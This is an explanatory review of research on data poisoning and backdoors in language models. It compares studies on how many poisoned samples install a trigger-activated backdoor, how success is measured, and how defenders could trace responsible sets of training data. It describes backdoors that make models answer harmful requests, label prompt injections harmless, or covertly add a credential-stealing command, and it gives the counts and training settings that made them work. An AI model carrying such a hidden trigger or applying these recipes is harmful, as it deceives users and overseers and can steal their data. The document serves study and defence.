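# Group Effects in Data Poisoning: The Critical Number of Poisoned Samples and the Search for Responsible Sets

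## Poisoned training data, backdoors and how success is measured

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through its training data. The attacker inserts or alters some of the training examples, and ordinary training on them changes the model's behaviour without the attacker ever touching the finished model. According to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025), the first known case dates from 2006, when researchers poisoned a system that generated signatures for computer worms. Later attacks targeted spam filters, image classifiers, malware detectors and language models.

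In many of these attacks, a few poisoned examples do nothing, but a somewhat larger number works almost every time. Someone who later tests the examples one at a time may find that no single one seems to matter. It is less obvious than it sounds that a defender should therefore look for whole sets of examples.

### Training as a series of small adjustments

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable values, its parameters. Training usually starts from random values and changes them in small steps, and each step aims to lower a loss, a number that is high when the model's outputs fit the training data badly. A language model predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so its loss on a document is low when it gave high probability to the tokens that really came next. The gradient records how the loss would change if each parameter moved a little,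 and a training step moves the parameters a short way in the opposite direction:

$$\theta^{(t+1)} = \theta^{(t)} - \eta \, \frac{1}{|B|} \sum_{z \in B} \nabla_\theta \, \ell(z, \theta^{(t)})$$

Here $\theta^{(t)}$ is the parameters after $t$ steps, $B$ is the current batch of training samples, $\ell(z,\theta)$ is the loss on sample $z$, and $\eta$ is the step size. Practical optimisers refine this rule without changing the basic idea. A training sample can affect the model only through its own term in these sums. That term is added to those of the other samples in the batch, and each step starts from the parameters that earlier steps produced.

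Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a language model learns from a very large amount of general text, much of it from the public web. Fine-tuning is a shorter, later stage that continues training on a smaller data set to fit the model to a task or a style of answering. An attacker can poison either stage, because anyone can publish text on the web and fine-tuning data often comes from outside contractors.

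### A harmless backdoor

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) built a harmless attack that shows all the parts of a backdoor. They wanted a language model that writes English as usual but switches to German after a certain phrase.

To make each poisoned sample, they took 2,048 tokens of text from the Pile, a large public collection, and inserted three Latin-sounding words, "Servius Astrumando Harmoniastra", at a random position. They then replaced the next 300 tokens with a machine translation into German. They mixed these samples into the ordinary training data of Pythia, an open family of language models, and resumed pretraining the 6.9-billion-parameter version from a checkpoint from halfway through training.

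The altered text is a *poisoned sample*, a training example that an attacker has inserted or modified to change what the model learns. The three words are the *trigger*. The *backdoor* is the learned behaviour that appears only when the trigger is in the input, here the switch to German. The model continues a prompt about a late harvest in English, but switches to German when the three words follow the same prompt. The trigger works partly because clean text almost never contains those words, so clean samples do very little to train the model to continue in English after them.

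Switching to German was a practical choice of backdoor behaviour because it is easy to detect and a stronger model does not score better on it merely because it is stronger. It can also be detected during pretraining, unlike a backdoor that makes the model answer harmful requests, because a model without safety training will complete harmful text with or without the trigger.

Backdoors are older than large language models. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017), Chen, Liu and colleagues attacked face recognition. Their motivating case was a door-entry system that would mistake an intruder for an authorised employee if he wore a particular pair of reading glasses. They reported success rates above 90 per cent after adding about 50 poisoned samples to roughly 600,000 clean ones.

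### Three things an attacker may want

*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than a hundred papers, divides poisoning attacks by goal. The division matters because what counts as a successful attack depends on the goal.

A *backdoor attack* targets any input that contains the trigger. The attacker needs access to both the training data and the model's input, where the trigger must be inserted. Once the backdoor is in place, adding the three trigger words to any English prompt makes the model produce German.

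A *targeted attack* aims to change the model's output on one chosen input, or a small set of them, without modifying those inputs, so there is no trigger to find. In the German example, the model would answer one particular request for a bread recipe in German and everything else in English. Many targeted attacks, and some backdoor attacks, are "clean-label", meaning that the attacker alters the training inputs but leaves their labels correct, so a person checking the labels sees nothing wrong.

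*Indiscriminate poisoning*, which NIST calls availability poisoning, aims to make the model worse for everyone. A crude version, label flipping, gives training examples wrong labels. NIST notes that it may require poisoning a large percentage of the data.

General damage is also the easiest of the three to notice, because it lowers the test scores that developers already watch. The other two barely change those scores. *SAGE* (2026), a proposal for cleaning poisoned data sets, explains that a targeted attack changes the output on a single input, and that a backdoor has no effect on a clean test set because no test input contains the trigger.

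### Measuring whether it worked

The standard measure for a backdoor is the *attack success rate*, the share of triggered test inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted. Souly and colleagues append the trigger to prompts, let the model continue, and record the percentage of continuations that switch language. For classifiers, *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) follows the usual practice of putting the trigger only on test samples whose true class is not the attacker's target class. It then counts how many of these the model assigns to the target class. Without that restriction, an image that already belonged to the target class would count as a successful attack when the model classified it correctly.

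Even so, the baseline attack success rate can be above zero. A classifier that guessed at random among ten classes would reach 10 per cent with no poison. An unpoisoned language model hardly ever switches to German in the middle of an English text, which is another advantage of the German example.

The attacker also wants the model to seem to work normally, so attack papers report *clean accuracy* as well. In classification, this is accuracy on unmodified inputs. In the German experiment, it is the share of prompts without the trigger on which the model stays in its original language. Souly and colleagues add a third measure, near-trigger accuracy, which is how often the model correctly ignores an inserted phrase that resembles the trigger. Users are more likely to find a backdoor by accident if any odd Latin-looking phrase can activate it.

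Poisoning barely showed in the benchmark scores of one of their Pythia models. Near the end of pretraining, they trained it on five batches made up entirely of poisoned samples, followed by 995 clean ones. Across eight standard benchmarks, the largest difference from the clean model was one percentage point, on a logic test, and the poisoned model scored slightly better on several.

Some attacks are measured by degree rather than as a success or failure for each output. In another experiment, Souly and colleagues used a trigger meant to make the model produce gibberish. They measured the increase in perplexity, which is roughly how improbable the generated text is, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack. Perplexity increases and attack success rates are not interchangeable, although both are often called "success".

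A single targeted attack on one chosen input either works or fails, so a "success rate" has to be an average over many attacks, each with its own target. The targets are typically random picks from the test set, and *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) objects that the average hides how much harder some inputs are to attack than others. An 80 per cent success rate could mean that attacks on every target succeed 80 per cent of the time, or that attacks always succeed on 80 per cent of targets and never on the rest.

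### Count and rate

There are two ways to say how much poison an attack used. The *poison count* is the absolute number of poisoned samples. The *poison rate* is their share of the training data, which *NT-ML* (2025), a paper on backdoor defence, writes in the standard form

$$\gamma = \frac{|D_p|}{|D_b| + |D_p|}$$

with $D_p$ for the poisoned samples and $D_b$ for the benign ones. On a fixed data set the two carry the same information, and for years it made little difference which one a paper reported. They come apart when the data grow.

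In a training set of one million documents, 250 poisoned documents are 0.025 per cent of the data. In a set of one hundred million, the same 250 are 0.00025 per cent. If an attack's success depended on the rate, the attacker would need 25,000 poisoned documents in the larger set for the same effect, whereas 250 would still be enough if success depended on the count. Training on more text would therefore make large models safer in the first case but not in the second. Earlier work on poisoned pretraining mostly assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data. Souly and colleagues argue that success depends on the count, chiefly because 250 documents were enough for the gibberish attack on every size of model they pretrained.

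The poisoning rate also depends on whether it is measured in tokens or documents. Their 250 poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, or 420,000 in total. That is 0.0035 per cent of the training tokens for their smallest model (600 million parameters) and 0.00016 per cent for their largest (13 billion). The rate per document would be different if poisoned documents were longer or shorter on average than clean ones.

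The rate is still useful for estimating how hard it is to find the poison by checking documents at random. On average, a reader would have to read about 4,000 documents to find a poisoned one in the smaller training set and about 400,000 in the larger one.

### The defender's problem

Suppose a user reports that the model answered an English prompt in German. The developer has the model, the prompt and the training data, and wants to know which samples caused the error. Tracing a deployed model's error on an input back to the training examples that caused it is commonly called poison forensics, as in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024).

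If the developer happens to notice the three Latin-sounding words in the prompt, a text search will find every document that contains them within minutes. But a trigger can also be a sentence structure, a writing style, a pattern of punctuation or the mention of some future event, and a targeted attack has no trigger at all. In those cases, the developer has to find the poisoned samples by their effect on the model. The developer also has to avoid deleting more than necessary, since deleting the whole training set would stop any attack. *SAGE* therefore judges a cleaned data set by whether the attack fails, how close accuracy stays to what clean training would have given, and how little data was discarded.

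"Caused" needs a definition here, and the usual one is a comparison with training that did not happen. *GUDA* (2026), which traces the outputs of image generators to their training data, puts it as a question: how would the model behave if this group of samples had been absent during training? Write $D$ for the training set, $\theta_D$ for the parameters that training on $D$ produces, and $f$ for the quantity of interest, which could be the attack success rate or the loss on one particular test input. The *leave-one-out effect* of a sample $z$ is the change in $f$ when the developer removes $z$ and retrains:

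$$\Delta(z) = f(\theta_{D \setminus \{z\}}) - f(\theta_D)$$

The *group effect* of a set $S$ is the same difference with the whole set removed at once:

$$\Delta(S) = f(\theta_{D \setminus S}) - f(\theta_D)$$

When $f$ is the attack success rate, a strongly negative value means that the attack depended on the removed samples. When $f$ is the loss on the correct, English continuation, the value is also negative if the removal weakens the attack, because that loss falls. A slight shift can appear in the loss even when the number of successes doesn't change.

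Measuring these effects directly takes many training runs. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, point out that finding the leave-one-out effects of all $n$ samples requires training $n+1$ models, assuming that training always gives the same result. In practice, the random starting values and the order of the batches change the outcome even when the data stay the same, so the effects have to be averaged over repeated runs, and halving the error takes about four times as many runs. *LoRIF* (2026) measured the effects of removing 50 sequences, one at a time, from a toy training set of 1,024 text sequences. It used 50 repetitions, each with the same starting values and batch order with and without the missing sequence, for a total of 2,550 training runs. Group effects are steadier, as *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector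 Products* (2025) notes, because removing many samples tends to change the model more than the noise does.

Influence functions are appealing because they estimate the effect of removing samples without retraining. A further shortcut is to score each sample separately and add up the scores to estimate the effect of removing a group. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026) state in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* that this additivity comes from the linear approximation in the standard formula. Under exact retraining, the individual effects need not add up to the group effect. In a hypothetical case, 250 poisoned documents give an attack a success rate of 98 per cent. Removing any single document and retraining leaves the rate at 98 per cent, but removing all 250 reduces it to zero. The leave-one-out effects therefore sum to zero, while the group effect is a drop of 98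 percentage points.

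## How many poisoned samples attacks have needed

Experiments that look for a critical number work like dose-response trials in medicine. Researchers train many copies of a model with different numbers of poisoned samples and record how often the trigger works in each. To learn whether the number of poisoned samples or their share of the data matters, they must also vary the amount of clean data separately. They should repeat every setting with several random seeds, which fix a run's starting values and the order of its data, because a single lucky run can look like a threshold. All this takes a lot of training, so most studies cut back on some part of it.

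### Pretraining from scratch

In October 2025, Souly and colleagues described their gibberish experiment as the largest test of poisoned pretraining to date. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a standard ratio, so the largest models were trained on 260 billion tokens. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice the standard amount, which made eight combinations of model size and data. For each combination, they trained versions with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents scattered at random through the text, and they used three random seeds for each version, for a total of 72 models.

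The attack failed with 100 documents but worked on all eight combinations with 250 and with 500. At the end of training, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200, and an increase of 50 was enough to count as success. By then the 13-billion-parameter models had been trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the 600-million-parameter models given the standard amount. An earlier pretraining study by Zhang and colleagues (2024) let the attacker control 0.1 per cent of the data. That share of the largest training set here would be 260 million tokens, whereas the 250 documents contained 420,000.

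Large and small models picked up the backdoor at about the same stage of training, which also suggests that clean text does not dilute the poison. Halfway through training, each model has read about half of its poisoned documents, whatever its size, but a large model has read far more clean text than a small one, so dilution should have made the large models pick up the backdoor later. The timing matched most closely with 500 poisoned documents, where the ranges across seeds overlapped throughout training.

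However, with only three counts tested, the results place the critical number for this attack between 100 and 250 but don't show where in that range it falls, or whether success rises gradually or jumps. Model size and data size also grew together in most of the runs. Souly and colleagues discuss a finding by Bowen and colleagues (2024) that larger models are more susceptible to poison, so a large model's quicker learning could be offsetting some real dilution by its extra clean text. Only the runs with the 600-million and 2-billion-parameter models varied data size separately from model size, over a fourfold range. The distinction need not matter to an attacker, because developers do give larger models more text, but it matters for any claim that the amount of clean data is irrelevant in itself.

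### Resuming a half-trained model

The German-switching runs on Pythia cover a range of poison rates with less compute. Souly and colleagues resumed training for 300 steps of 1,024 samples each, with poison rates from 0.1 to 5 per cent, so the total number of poisoned samples ranged from about 300 to about 15,000. The high-rate runs learned the backdoor in fewer steps. But when the researchers plotted attack success against the number of poisoned samples seen so far, the curves for the different rates largely coincided, except that runs with a very high share of poison in each batch needed more poisoned samples.

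Each point on those curves is a snapshot taken during training, not a separate model trained to the end with that many poisoned samples. Neighbouring points are therefore not independent, and the plot is closer to a learning curve than to a dose-response curve. It is still good evidence about dilution, because a low-rate run has trained on much more clean text than a high-rate run with the same number of poisoned samples.

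Another test varied how much clean text came before the poison. The researchers took Pythia after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 of its 143,000 training batches and gave each version up to ten batches that contained only poisoned samples. They used the same small step size for all three, since the normal schedule would have given the earlier versions larger steps. All three reached a high success rate after four batches, or about 4,100 samples. This count is not very comparable to the 250 documents of the gibberish attack, because here the poisoned samples were not mixed with clean text.

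When training continued on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps, the attack's success rate slowly fell from nearly perfect in every run. How fast it fell depended on how the poison had been mixed in. The number of poisoned samples that installs a backdoor may therefore be too small to make it last through the rest of training.

### Fine-tuning with more and more clean data

Fine-tuning sets are small enough for researchers to vary the clean data by a factor of a hundred. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger followed them. The clean data ranged from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, with the poison mixed in at random, and the model went through everything once. For each setting they trained five models and highlighted the median. Success depended almost entirely on the poison count. (For every poisoned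 sample, the set also contained a harmful question without the trigger and a refusal, so a higher count meant more examples of correct behaviour too.)

To put a number on "almost", they let a program search for a simple equation that fitted the results:

$$\text{ASR}(\beta, n) = 0.86 \cdot n^{-0.86^{\beta}}$$

Here $\beta$ is the number of poisoned samples and $n$ is the size of the fine-tuning set. As $\beta$ grows, the exponent $0.86^{\beta}$ shrinks towards zero, the term in $n$ approaches one, and the success rate levels off at 86 per cent. Solving the equation for a success rate of 50 per cent gives about 17 poisoned samples when $n$ is 1,000 and about 20 when $n$ is 100,000. The required count therefore grows with the data, but only as the logarithm of the logarithm of $n$. The equation for the Pythia runs does not contain $n$.

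Souly and colleagues warn that many different formulas would fit equally well within the range they tested, and that small changes to the data can produce a different one. Their formula for a different model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, predicts 80 per cent success with about 32 poisoned samples in a set of 1,000, well below the number they observed. Rounding in the printed coefficients might explain the gap.

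They also tested the German-switching attack on GPT-3.5-turbo, fine-tuning it through OpenAI's public service on 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total. At each size, the attack's success rate passed 80 per cent somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned samples. They ran each setting near this transition two or three times, but with 100,000 examples, where a run is expensive, they ran most other settings only once.

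The step size made a bigger difference than the clean data. OpenAI's service lets customers scale the step size with a multiplier. On 1,000 examples, the number of poisoned samples needed for 80 per cent success fell from 90 to 20 as the multiplier rose from 1 to 16. Attacks on Llama also needed more poisoned samples when the steps were smaller. An attacker who contributes samples to someone else's fine-tuning set usually will not know this setting, so they cannot know the critical number very precisely.

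The position of the poisoned samples in the training order also matters. When they all came at the end of Llama's fine-tuning, 100 were enough for the attack to work but 20 were not. Poison at the beginning mostly failed because the clean fine-tuning that followed gradually removed the backdoor. Late poison also failed when the step size was reduced steadily to the end of training. The near-constant counts hold for poison scattered at random, which is the most realistic case.

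### Finer sweeps

Most of these experiments tested widely spaced numbers of poisoned samples. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) shows what that spacing can hide. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, is a lightweight kind of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on, called an adapter, and leaves the original model unchanged. Lelle trained adapters for Qwen 2.5, an open model family, to recognise prompt injections, which are inputs that try to hijack a language model. The trigger was meant to make the model label any injection harmless. The clean training set was always the same 546 examples.

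In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the attack success rate rose steeply but gradually with the number of poisoned samples. The first sweep, which used one seed, made the rise look like a jump because it had no results between 10 samples, where the rate was 1.7 per cent, and 25, where it was 100 per cent. Lelle then trained three adapters at every count from 15 to 24. The average success rate was 31 per cent at 15, 46 per cent at 18, 73 per cent at 20 and 92 per cent at 23. The rise was not perfectly regular, as the average dropped to 69 per cent at 22.

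The results also varied most in the middle of the climb. With 22 poisoned samples, the standard deviation across seeds was 22 percentage points, compared with 2 points with 23 samples. Lelle concludes that some examples are more effective poison than others and that a lucky draw of 22 can be enough. That may be right, but the same seed also set the adapter's starting values and the order of the data, so the experiment can't separate their effects from the effect of which examples were drawn.

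On the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the attack's success rate rose with fewer poisoned samples than on the smaller model. It averaged 26 per cent at 5 poisoned samples, 66 per cent at 7, 85 per cent at 10 and 96 per cent at 15. The three runs at 5 samples gave 3, 15 and 58 per cent. Since both models were trained on the same data, the larger one learned the backdoor from fewer samples, as Bowen and colleagues would predict. That makes it more plausible that the constant number of poisoned samples needed in pretraining results from two effects that roughly cancel, though comparing two models on a small fine-tuning task can't establish this.

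Changing the adapter, trigger or model also moved the transition. At 25 poisoned samples, where the original 1.5-billion-parameter adapter succeeded every time, an adapter with half the capacity averaged 53 per cent, and a different trigger phrase averaged 79 per cent. On Llama 3.2, with 1 billion parameters, one of three seeds stayed at or below 30 per cent while the other two reached at least 70. Lelle's threshold of 23 is specific to one model, one trigger and one training recipe. The amount of clean data never changed, so the threshold also can't be used to tell whether success depends on the number of poisoned samples or their share of the training data.

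### When the answer depends on what counts as success

Tan, Huang and Li (2025), in *The 'Sure' Trap*, trained models to answer "Sure" to harmful requests that ended in a trigger word. The answer in each poisoned sample was only that word, with no harmful content. The attacker hopes the model will continue after "Sure" and give the harmful answer by itself. The attack can therefore be measured both by how often the model starts with "Sure" and by how often it provides something harmful.

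The experiments used 5 to 250 poisoned samples in fine-tuning sets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples. The results are medians of three runs per setting. On Llama models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, the share of answers that began with "Sure" rose to almost 100 per cent between 20 and 50 poisoned samples. The attack success rate, which counts only harmful answers, levelled off past about 50 samples, at roughly 80 per cent for the smaller model. It varied more between runs than the "Sure" rate. Neither the size of the data set nor the size of the model made much difference.

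GPT-3.5-turbo also learned to reply "Sure" once the number of poisoned samples passed about 50, but it stopped there and hardly ever went on to give a harmful answer, even when Tan and colleagues raised the number to 400. The critical number for replying "Sure" was therefore about 50, the same as for Llama, and they found none up to 400 for giving harmful answers.

In a further experiment, the fine-tuning data contained no harmful prompts, and the trigger was attached to harmless ones. The "Sure" response now needed about 150 poisoned samples, three times as many as before. Only about 20 per cent of the smaller Llama model's answers were harmful with the trigger, compared with 5 per cent without it. The trigger and the reply were unchanged, so changing the prompts alone moved the threshold more than a tenfold change in data size had in the main experiment.

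### A backdoor that needed about a thousand

The counts so far range from about ten to a few hundred. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) report a much higher count for a model that acts as a software agent, carrying out requests by issuing commands to a computer. The backdoor adds a second command that steals the user's passwords and keys whenever the system date is in 2026. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model 161 times, varying the number of poisoned examples from 25 to 3,181 and the number of clean ones from 795 to 3,181, with four seeds per combination around the transition to an installed backdoor. They counted the backdoor as installed if it fired on at least 90 per cent of triggered requests.

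No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached that level, regardless of the amount of clean data. Success became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples. Pallakonda and colleagues conclude that, as in pretraining, success depends on the number of poisoned examples rather than their proportion of the data.

Some of the evidence for this is fairly thin. When they grouped the runs by poison rate, 22 of 48 installed the backdoor at rates between 25 and 35 per cent, but only 6 of 17 did so between 35 and 45 per cent. They take the dip as a sign that the rate is not what matters. With only 17 runs in the second group, the dip could easily be chance, and overall the success rate rises with the poison rate, from 0 of 18 runs in the lowest group to 4 of 4 in the highest. Some of that rise is expected, since runs with higher poison rates also tended to have more poisoned samples. The stronger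 evidence comes from the smallest clean set, where 750 poisoned examples make up almost half of the data and attacks with fewer still failed.

This shows that a high rate is not sufficient. The sweep hardly tests whether a large count is sufficient at a very low rate. With 1,000 poisoned examples and the largest clean set, the rate is still 24 per cent, thousands of times higher than in the pretraining runs. Every run also went through its data twice, so runs with larger clean sets had more training steps.

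The paper also argues that the number of poisoned examples determines whether a backdoor installs, not how strong it becomes. The backdoor does fire almost every time in its fully poisoned models, with 3,181 examples. But with 2,000 poisoned and 2,386 clean examples, the four seeds ended with success rates of 99.7, 99.6, 88.6 and 23.1 per cent. Two of them therefore fell below the 90 per cent threshold for success, one only narrowly. The final training losses did not distinguish these runs, since all four were within 0.007 of each other. Success starts to be common at "about 1,000" poisoned examples, but it was still unreliable at 2,000.

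### What clean data does change

An earlier paper, *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (Carlini and Terzis, 2021), also examined the absolute count, using models that learn to match images and captions. An attack with 300 poisoned samples remained effective as the training set grew from 50,000 to 3 million examples, but an attack with 75 did not. Adding clean data can evidently weaken an attack that has barely enough poisoned samples, even if it doesn't affect one that has more than enough.

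The equation for Llama has the same feature. At 50 poisoned samples, it gives a success rate of about 86 per cent in a dataset of 1,000 and 85 per cent in a dataset of 100,000. At 15 samples, the figures are 42 and 26 per cent. A researcher who tested only 50 samples and above would therefore miss the effect of dataset size. "Near-constant" is a fair description of the number of poisoned samples needed for reliable success, but below that number the success rate depends on the size of the dataset.

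Clean data also trains the model not to activate the backdoor when the trigger is absent. In the experiment of Pallakonda and colleagues, 63 of the 161 runs installed the backdoor. Of the 36 such models trained on at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 activated it on no more than 2 per cent of requests without the trigger, compared with only 7 of the 27 trained on mostly poisoned examples. With the smallest clean set, the typical installed model sent out the stolen data on 94 per cent of ordinary requests. The attack succeeded by the usual measure, but it was useless as a hidden backdoor because any user who checked the model's commands would notice it.

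Tan and colleagues saw a milder version of this. With few poisoned samples, their models sometimes said "Sure" without the trigger, but this faded once the count reached 50 to 100. The models seem to have learned the response slightly before they learned to give it only when the trigger was present.

### The counts side by side

| Study | Model | Stage | Behaviour after the trigger | Counts tested | Transition |
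|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | New models, 600M to 13B | Pretraining | Gibberish | 100, 250, 500 | Between 100 and 250 |
| Souly and colleagues | Pythia 6.9B | Resumed pretraining | Switch to German | Up to ten batches of pure poison | High success after four batches (about 4,100 samples) |
| Souly and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Fine-tuning | Answers harmful requests | Include 20 and 100 | 50% success at about 17 to 20, from the fitted equation |
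| Souly and colleagues | GPT-3.5-turbo | Fine-tuning | Switch to German | Up to 180 | 80% success at 50 to 90; 20 to 90 with other step sizes |
| Tan and colleagues | Llama 1B and 8B | Fine-tuning | "Sure", often followed by a harmful answer | 5 to 250 | 20 to 50 for "Sure"; about 150 without harmful prompts in training |
| Lelle | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Fine-tuning (LoRA) | Labels injections harmless | 0 to 50, with every count from 15 to 24 | Gradual; above 90% from 23 |
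| Lelle | Qwen 2.5 7B | Fine-tuning (LoRA) | Labels injections harmless | 0 to 50 | Gradual; 96% at 15 |
| Pallakonda and colleagues | Qwen3 4B | Fine-tuning (LoRA) | Extra command that steals credentials | 25 to 3,181 | None below 750, common from about 1,000 |

When poisoned samples are scattered through the data, the critical number in these experiments ranges from about ten to about a thousand. The 2017 face-recognition attack used about 50, and some attacks of a different kind need only one. Neither 250 nor any other single number holds in general. Nobody has varied the behaviour alone across this range, so it is unclear how much of the spread comes from how complicated the behaviour is. Stealing credentials with a precise command looks harder to learn than saying "Sure", but the studies also differ in model, step size, trigger and number of passes over the data.

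The sample counts are also hard to compare because the studies repeated their training data a different number of times. Tan and colleagues trained on each poisoned sample once, and Pallakonda and colleagues went through their data twice. Lelle trained for 200 steps of 16 examples on a set of fewer than 600, so each sample was used between five and six times, and 23 poisoned samples produced about 130 exposures. The number of distinct samples matters to an attacker, who has to plant them, but the number of exposures may be the better measure for understanding how a model learns a backdoor. By that measure, Lelle's adapters needed more poison than the models of Tan and colleagues, even though they needed fewer distinct samples.

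The number of seeds limits how much can be concluded from an observed transition. Three successes in three runs are compatible, at the usual 95 per cent level, with a true success rate as low as 37 per cent. The 250-document result is better supported, because the attack succeeded with all eight combinations of model and data. If these count as repeats of one experiment, there were 24 successes in 24 runs, and the lower limit rises to 88 per cent. Pallakonda and colleagues decline to give a success probability for any single combination in their sweep, noting that two successes in four runs are compatible with anything from 7 to 93 per cent.

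The later studies all support the view that small absolute counts matter in fine-tuning, but none of them pretrained a model. The evidence on pretraining from scratch therefore still comes from the runs of Souly and colleagues, which used models of up to 13 billion parameters and tested behaviours simple enough to measure before any safety training.

Safety training can also weaken a backdoor. Souly and colleagues simulated this on a small scale by further fine-tuning GPT-3.5-turbo models, poisoned with 90 and 180 samples, on German questions with English answers. About a hundred of these examples were enough to bring the success rate of the German-switching backdoor below 30 per cent. On poisoned Pythia models, 2,000 such examples brought it almost to zero. This may not hold for larger models, in which Hubinger and colleagues (2024) found some backdoors that survived safety training. The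 counts in the table are for backdoors tested before any such training.

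## Why success can depend on a critical number

Attack success often rises steeply once there are enough poisoned samples, but this does not require an abrupt change inside the model. A small example with invented numbers illustrates how such a threshold can arise and why clean data can matter so little.

### One weight for the trigger

Suppose a model chooses between two outputs, the correct one and the attacker's, by adding up weighted features of the input. One feature equals 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. Its weight starts at zero, and each poisoned sample raises it by a fixed amount $a$, so after $k$ poisoned samples the weight is $ka$.

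Take a test input without the trigger, and let its clean margin $m$ be the lead that the correct output has over the attacker's. Adding the trigger cuts this lead to $m - ka$, so the output flips when

$$ka > m, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad k > \frac{m}{a}$$

The critical number for this input is $m/a$. It is high when the correct output leads by a large margin $m$, or when each poisoned sample reduces that margin by only a small amount $a$. If one sample can eliminate the margin, the critical number is one, and some attacks do work with a single sample.

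The amount of clean data does not appear in the formula. In a model that adds up weighted features, the gradient for each weight is proportional to the value of its feature. The trigger feature is zero in every clean sample, so training on any number of clean samples does not change the trigger weight. Clean data can still make the attack harder by raising $m$, since more training may increase the model's confidence in the correct output.

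Test inputs have different margins. If $F(t)$ is the share of them with a margin below $t$, the attack success rate is

$$\text{ASR}(k) = F(ka)$$

If every input had the same margin, the success rate would jump from 0 to 100 per cent at a particular number of poisoned samples. If margins vary, it rises more gradually. This could explain the results for Lelle's adapters, whose success rate rose from 31 per cent at 15 samples to 92 per cent at 23, although differences between training runs would also smooth the average.

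Real poisoned samples do not all push equally hard. With the usual loss for classifiers and language models, a poisoned sample's push is proportional to $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gives to the attacker's output. The push is nearly full size while $p$ is small, so a constant $a$ is a fair approximation below the threshold. At the threshold the push has shrunk to about half, and after that the weight grows more and more slowly.

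The prediction about step size fits the evidence less well. Since $a$ is proportional to the step size, steps 16 times larger should divide the critical number by 16. On GPT-3.5-turbo, Souly and colleagues saw it fall from 90 to 20, a factor of only 4.5.

### Smooth learning and a yes-or-no measure

Adding numbers to the example helps show how much of the threshold comes from the way researchers measure success. In this version of the example, the margin is the natural logarithm of the odds in favour of the correct output. Margins across inputs follow a bell curve with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1.5, and each poisoned sample adds 0.5 to the trigger weight. The model always gives the more probable output.

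| Poisoned samples | Trigger weight | Probability of the attacker's output on a typical input | Share of test inputs that flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.005% | 0% |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0.06% | 0% |
| 10 | 5 | 0.7% | Below 0.1% |
| 15 | 7.5 | 8% | 5% |
| 20 | 10 | 50% | 50% |
| 25 | 12.5 | 92% | 95% |

The weight rises by the same amount from each row to the next, but the attack success rate barely changes over the first ten samples and then rises from 5 to 95 per cent between 15 and 25. The first ten samples add half the weight needed to flip a typical input, multiplying the odds of the attacker's output by about 150. A researcher who measured only the success rate at 10 and 25 samples would miss this effect and conclude that the attack fails with 10 and works with 25. The logarithm of the output's probability would reveal it, because it rises in an almost straight line from the first sample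 and levels off only near the end.

The threshold still matters in practice because users of the German-switching model see only its English or German output, not the log-probabilities. But poisoned samples can change the model even when the success rate is zero.

The equations that Souly and colleagues fitted to their results also rise smoothly. This is weak evidence against a real jump, because they let the search program use only addition, multiplication, division, powers and logarithms, so it was likely to return a smooth curve whether or not there was a jump.

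The gibberish attack had a graded measure, the increase in perplexity. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so a steady rise in the loss produces an accelerating rise in perplexity. An attack with 100 documents can therefore shift the model partway toward gibberish and still fall well short of the increase of 50 that counted as success. The network itself may also change suddenly. To test this, researchers would have to record log-probabilities at closely spaced poison counts and see whether they change abruptly too.

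### Crowding poison into a batch

In the simple model, it doesn't matter whether poisoned samples arrive one at a time or all at once, because their effects add up. Souly and colleagues tested something close to this on Pythia. They filled 10, 25 or 50 per cent of each poisoned batch with poisoned samples, and inserted such a batch at every step, every second step or every fifth step.

The spacing had no visible effect on the number of poisoned samples the attack needed. This fits the simple model, in which clean batches don't change the trigger weight. But when poisoned samples made up a larger share of a batch, the attack needed more of them to reach the same success rate, though slightly fewer training steps.

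Souly and colleagues suggest that a model has to take a certain number of successive gradient steps on poisoned data before it learns the backdoor. A batch with 512 poisoned samples still gives only one step. They offer this as a hypothesis for further work. The number of steps can't be the whole explanation, because putting more poisoned samples in each batch did reduce the number of steps needed by a few.

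The optimiser may be part of the reason. Training computes the gradients of all samples in a batch from the same parameters, so similar poisoned samples mostly repeat the same correction. With plain gradient descent, repeating a correction still lengthens the step proportionally. Adam, the most common optimiser for language models, divides each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients. If a parameter's gradient comes mainly from poisoned samples, having five times as many of them in a batch may hardly lengthen its step. This is speculation too, but repeating the experiment with plain gradient descent would test it.

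The distinction matters little for the 250-document result. A few hundred documents scattered through billions of tokens rarely fall into the same batch, so there are almost as many steps containing poison as poisoned samples. Souly and colleagues also expect crowding of poisoned samples within a batch to be unimportant in realistic attacks.

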